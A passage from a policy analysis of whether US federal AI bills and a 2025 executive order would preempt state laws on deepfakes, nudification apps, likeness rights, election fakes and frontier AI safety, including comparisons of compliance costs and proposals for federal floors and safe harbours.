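Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, also concludes that the ELVIS Act would probably survive, but finds the outcome less certain for New York's rule on synthetic performers in advertisements. That rule should be safe, however, because a digital replica must be identifiable as a particular person, which a synthetic performer by definition is not.

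The bill's exception for sexual material may not save all of Minnesota's nudification ban from preemption. The bill borrows its definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal child pornography law, which covers sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Minnesota's ban also covers breasts, buttocks and inner thighs. A realistic picture of a woman standing topless would break Minnesota's law and might fall outside the exception. The state would then have to argue that its ban regulates a product feature and does not protect likeness rights in expressive works. xAI's free-speech case depends on the pictures being expression, so a court that accepted it would also give xAI an argument for preemption. Replacing the borrowed definition with the broader one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers nudity, would remove most of the doubt.

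### The executive order and the general bills

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). President Trump supported them, demanding "one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an executive order on the subject.

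The order cannot repeal a state statute. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions would protect a ban on sexual images of children, but they do not mention adult nudification, likeness or elections. They apply to the proposed bill but not to the lawsuits. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, concluded in June that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise (WLF, 2026).

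That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft Great American AI Act that would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would have exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after release, including how companies offer a product and how people use it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt California's law on training-data summaries and part of the AI Transparency Act's watermarking rules.

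Under the draft, the survival of several state deepfake laws would have depended on whether they regulated developing a model or offering it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a law does rather than how a legislature words it. He compares this to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only Congress could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state could not control training by banning the sale of badly trained models. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which forbids developing a system with the intent to make unlawful deepfakes.

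Minnesota's ban would probably have passed the same test. Bullock is concerned with laws that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it develops a model, and xAI obeyed Minnesota's by turning off a feature for users in the state. Arkansas's duty of reasonable safeguards is less certain to have passed, because a developer might meet it either with a filter on the finished product or by removing nudity from the training data. Tennessee's offence of producing a tool designed for sexual images of minors would have been at risk, but its offences of possessing and distributing one would not. Likeness laws and election laws mostly concern publication, so nearly all of them would have survived.

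The sponsors rewrote the preemption clause within seven weeks. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, would stop states from adding obligations in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. No state deepfake law falls within these areas. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill preserves general laws, rules on use and deployment, and laws protecting minors. Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, records that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would preempt state safeguards.

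A Senate draft could be broader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to give developers a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. They had published no text. The duties would apply to the most advanced models, so the override might cover only state laws on those models, but "state AI laws" could also include a nudification ban. Klobuchar co-sponsors the NO FAKES Act, which has exceptions for sexual and election deepfakes, so she has some reason to want similar exceptions in this bill.

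| Measure | Likeness laws | Nudification laws | Election laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| NO FAKES Act, reportedly blocked | Older ones survive; newer ones lose some claims | Probably survive, with doubt about non-explicit nudity | Survive |
| December 2025 order, in force | Stand, but the government may sue | Stand, but the government may sue | Stand, but the government may sue |
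| Great American AI Act, June draft | Survive | Minnesota's probably survives; the Texas ban on development falls | Survive |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Senate draft, September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

House plans reported in November would make any federal rule a floor, leaving stronger state laws in place. Bills that have not passed will lapse and need to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could still lead to a federal standard.

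### Do the state laws conflict?

Supporters of preemption usually argue that state laws conflict, that obeying all of them is impossible or too expensive, and that one federal rule would solve the problem while protecting people at least as well. Each claim could be true for one type of deepfake law and false for another.

Nearly all the differences between state deepfake laws are differences in strictness, not conflicts in which obeying one law means breaking another. A company can therefore satisfy both laws by following the stricter one. Texas exempts developers from its intimate-image offence and Minnesota fines them, but Texas does not require anyone to offer nude edits, so a developer can follow Minnesota's rule in both states. The seven states' AI likeness laws are also compatible, and no state requires a campaign to run an ad that another state bans.

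The closest thing to a true conflict between state laws involves platforms. A 2021 Texas law, still in litigation, forbids the largest social networks from removing Texans' posts because of their viewpoint. California's AB 2655 would have made the same networks remove or label certain fakes that hurt a candidate, but not fakes that flattered one, so complying with it might have violated the Texas law. A network might have avoided the conflict by hiding the post only from viewers in California. A court has since struck down the California law under Section 230, and neither statute applies to a company just because it makes a generator.

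States could still pass conflicting laws. One might require a visible mark on every AI image, while another, worried about compelled speech, might protect the right to remove it. A federal rule limited to labelling formats would prevent that conflict without affecting other state rules.

### Is compliance too expensive?

Supporters of preemption seldom give figures for what a patchwork of state laws costs. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasting the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork", but includes no estimate of that cost from him or the other sponsors. Trump argued in his order that fifty regimes make compliance harder "by definition", especially for start-ups. That count exaggerates the burden on a company that makes a generator,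 because only about five states have an intimate-image law that could apply to it, and no state election law places a duty on it.

Complying with different state laws does impose some real costs. A start-up has to pay a lawyer to read the laws of 48 states, even though most of them do not apply to it. The definitions also differ enough to affect engineering. A filter built to detect explicit sexual acts will miss much of what Minnesota forbids, and a test for voices that fool listeners will miss the obvious imitations that Tennessee covers. This work is a heavier burden for a company of six people than for a large developer, which can spread the cost over millions of users.

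A single national rule can, however, cost a company more than the patchwork of state laws. In the invented example of an image-editing feature, withdrawing the feature nationwide cost over six times as much as geofencing it in one strict state, so a federal ban as strict as Minnesota's would cost that company far more than the patchwork. A company would save money only if the federal rule was more lenient than the strictest state's, or if so many states were strict that separate versions were no longer worth the expense. For firms that ask for one national standard, its strictness matters at least as much as the number of rules.

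State officials and advocacy groups mostly respond by defending the protections in state laws, not by disputing the cost of compliance. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the moratorium, and their letter listed laws against explicit AI images and election deepfakes among those at risk. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the state laws' floor into "a federal ceiling". These are good reasons to be wary of broad preemption, but they are not evidence that compliance costs are small. Neither side has published an estimate of what the maker of an AI generator spends to comply with state deepfake laws.

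### Would one federal rule replace the others?

NetChoice complained that the NO FAKES Act "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised", and the bill's text supports the complaint. A voice company would have to follow the federal Act as well as the Tennessee, Illinois and California statutes that predate the bill's preemption cutoff of 2 January 2025, along with any laws that survive in other states.

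The cutoff also favors states that legislated early, whether or not their laws are better. Illinois keeps its rule because it took effect on January 1, 2025, while Washington loses part of a broader rule because its legislature did not act until 2026.

A preemption clause can also remove uncertainty about fifty statutes but create uncertainty about its own wording. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have had no firm precedent for interpreting it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. Judges might have needed most of the three-year preemption period to decide which laws the clause displaced, and states could have enforced those laws again once the period ended.

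The FRONTIER Act and the June draft also exempt laws of general application from preemption, which Virginia and Oregon used against Musk's companies over Grok. If Congress displaced every state deepfake statute but kept that exemption, attorneys general could still sue a developer under fifty consumer protection acts. To prevent this, Congress would have to stop states from enforcing ordinary rules against deception and unfair practices whenever the product was an AI system, and neither bill does so.

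### Would people be as well protected?

A federal law would probably protect more people's likenesses. Most states have no statute written for digital replicas, and the NO FAKES Act would give their residents a claim worth at least $5,000 per work against an individual, or $25,000 against a company. Washington's law, by comparison, sets a fixed sum of up to $3,000. Washington residents would lose their state's compensation for mental distress, but only in cases about expressive works. The old right of publicity would still cover advertisements.

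For sexual images of adults, existing federal law is a poor substitute for the strictest state laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only once someone publishes the image or threatens to. It gives the victim no right to sue, and the FTC alone enforces the removal rule. The NO FAKES Act's tool clause requires a "specifically identified" person, while an undressing app works on whoever appears in the uploaded photograph. If a man uses such an app to make a nude video of a woman he knows and keeps it on his phone, neither federal measure would give her a claim against the app. Minnesota's ban would, if a court allowed its enforcement. Broad preemption in this area would remove the only kind of rule that applies before the image exists.

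Preempting state election deepfake laws would leave no federal law in their place, because Congress has not passed one. Candidates would have defamation suits and fact-checkers, roughly what they already have in California after Judge Mendez's rulings.

Obernolte and Trahan make a different argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that risks from AI "don't stop at state lines". That is true of deepfakes. A man in a state with no ban can make a fake nude image from a photograph of a woman in Duluth, and Minnesota may struggle to do anything about it. This is a reason for Congress to set a national minimum that strengthens protections in lenient states, but it does not justify weakening Minnesota's law.

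### Frontier safety laws

The patchwork argument is often about a different group of laws, which address catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. They must also issue a report with each new model and give prompt notice of serious incidents.

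| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and model reports | Required | Required, in substantially identical terms |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations |
| Ownership and business filings with a state agency | None | Required |
| Power to write detailed rules | Limited to recommending updated definitions | State financial regulator |

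Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the two laws and those of a 2026 Illinois law substantially identical. In the table, the laws differ only in how strict they are. A developer that reports each incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The New York filing is a form that California does not require.

One document could satisfy both laws, and a developer has little reason to write two. A framework on a public website is visible in every state, so publication is non-divisible in Bradford's sense, unlike a filter that a company can turn on or off by location. Nobody can yet check how developers respond to both laws, because New York's is not due to take effect until January 2027. California's experience suggests the shared document may be thin. Bullock describes xAI's framework as "barebones" and thinks California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's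 regulator could write stricter rules, and a company would then have to choose between improving the document for everyone and adding a New York supplement.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the similarity arose because the most demanding state bills failed and the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Legislators could copy one another because the leading companies were already publishing such documents. Deepfake laws had no comparable starting point, so states attached them to revenge porn statutes, publicity rights, campaign finance rules and drug paraphernalia tests, which is why their definitions vary so much.

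Preemption in this area would therefore remove very little conflict. Bullock instead bases his case for a federal law on regulatory capacity. He argues that the federal government has far more expertise than any state, needs years to build a competent regulator, and can write binding standards for auditors. Those arguments hold even if every state law is identical. They do not easily apply to nudification, because an attorney general's staff can test a public generator from an office computer.

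The FRONTIER Act would therefore preempt the laws on which the states already agree and leave in place those on which they differ. That makes sense if Congress is matching preemption to the subjects it regulates, as Trahan's office describes it. But it does little for a developer who objects to having fifty different deepfake rules.

### Floors, definitions and safe harbours

Congress could strengthen protection without preempting state laws by setting a federal minimum. A law modelled on Arkansas's could require generators to have reasonable safeguards against non-consensual nudity, extending that duty to states that now punish only users. Minnesota could keep its stricter ban. Developers would still face different state laws, but many would have to build better filters for the whole country, which would make it cheaper to comply with the stricter states' laws.

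Shared definitions would be cheaper and less contentious than preemption. If Congress or a federal standards body published definitions of a digital replica and an intimate image, states could adopt the wording while choosing their own duties and penalties. A developer could then build one classifier and adjust how the product uses its results in each state. The savings would be modest, since the larger disagreements are about who is liable. Defendants might also argue that states may not regulate anything beyond a voluntary federal definition.

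The states could also adopt a uniform law themselves. The Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts model statutes, produced the commercial code that governs sales across the country. But few states adopted its 2018 model act on intimate images, perhaps because many already had their own laws and legislators saw no reason to replace them. A model act on AI generators would face that obstacle in only about five states, so this would be a good time to write one.

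A safe harbour would deal with xAI's objection that Minnesota punishes a company for a single failure however good its filters are. Congress could exempt developers from state penalties for the occasional picture that gets past their filters if they meet a tested standard, such as a maximum failure rate on a fixed set of prompts. Victims could keep their right to have images removed and to sue the person who made them, and states could still enforce their bans against companies that failed the test.

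The standard would have to be demanding, because even a low failure rate can produce many victims. If a popular generator received 100,000 abusive requests in a month and let 0.5 per cent through, it would make 500 pictures. The FTC or the state attorneys general would also need to choose the testers or repeat the tests themselves. Bullock warns that under the Illinois law, where AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, competition will favour auditors who cause the least trouble. A deepfake standard tested by the developer's own contractor would have the same weakness.

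One supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The same condition would suit a safe harbour for generators. If state penalties ended when the president signed the bill and the testing standard took two years to write, developers would have immunity for those two years without having shown that their filters worked.
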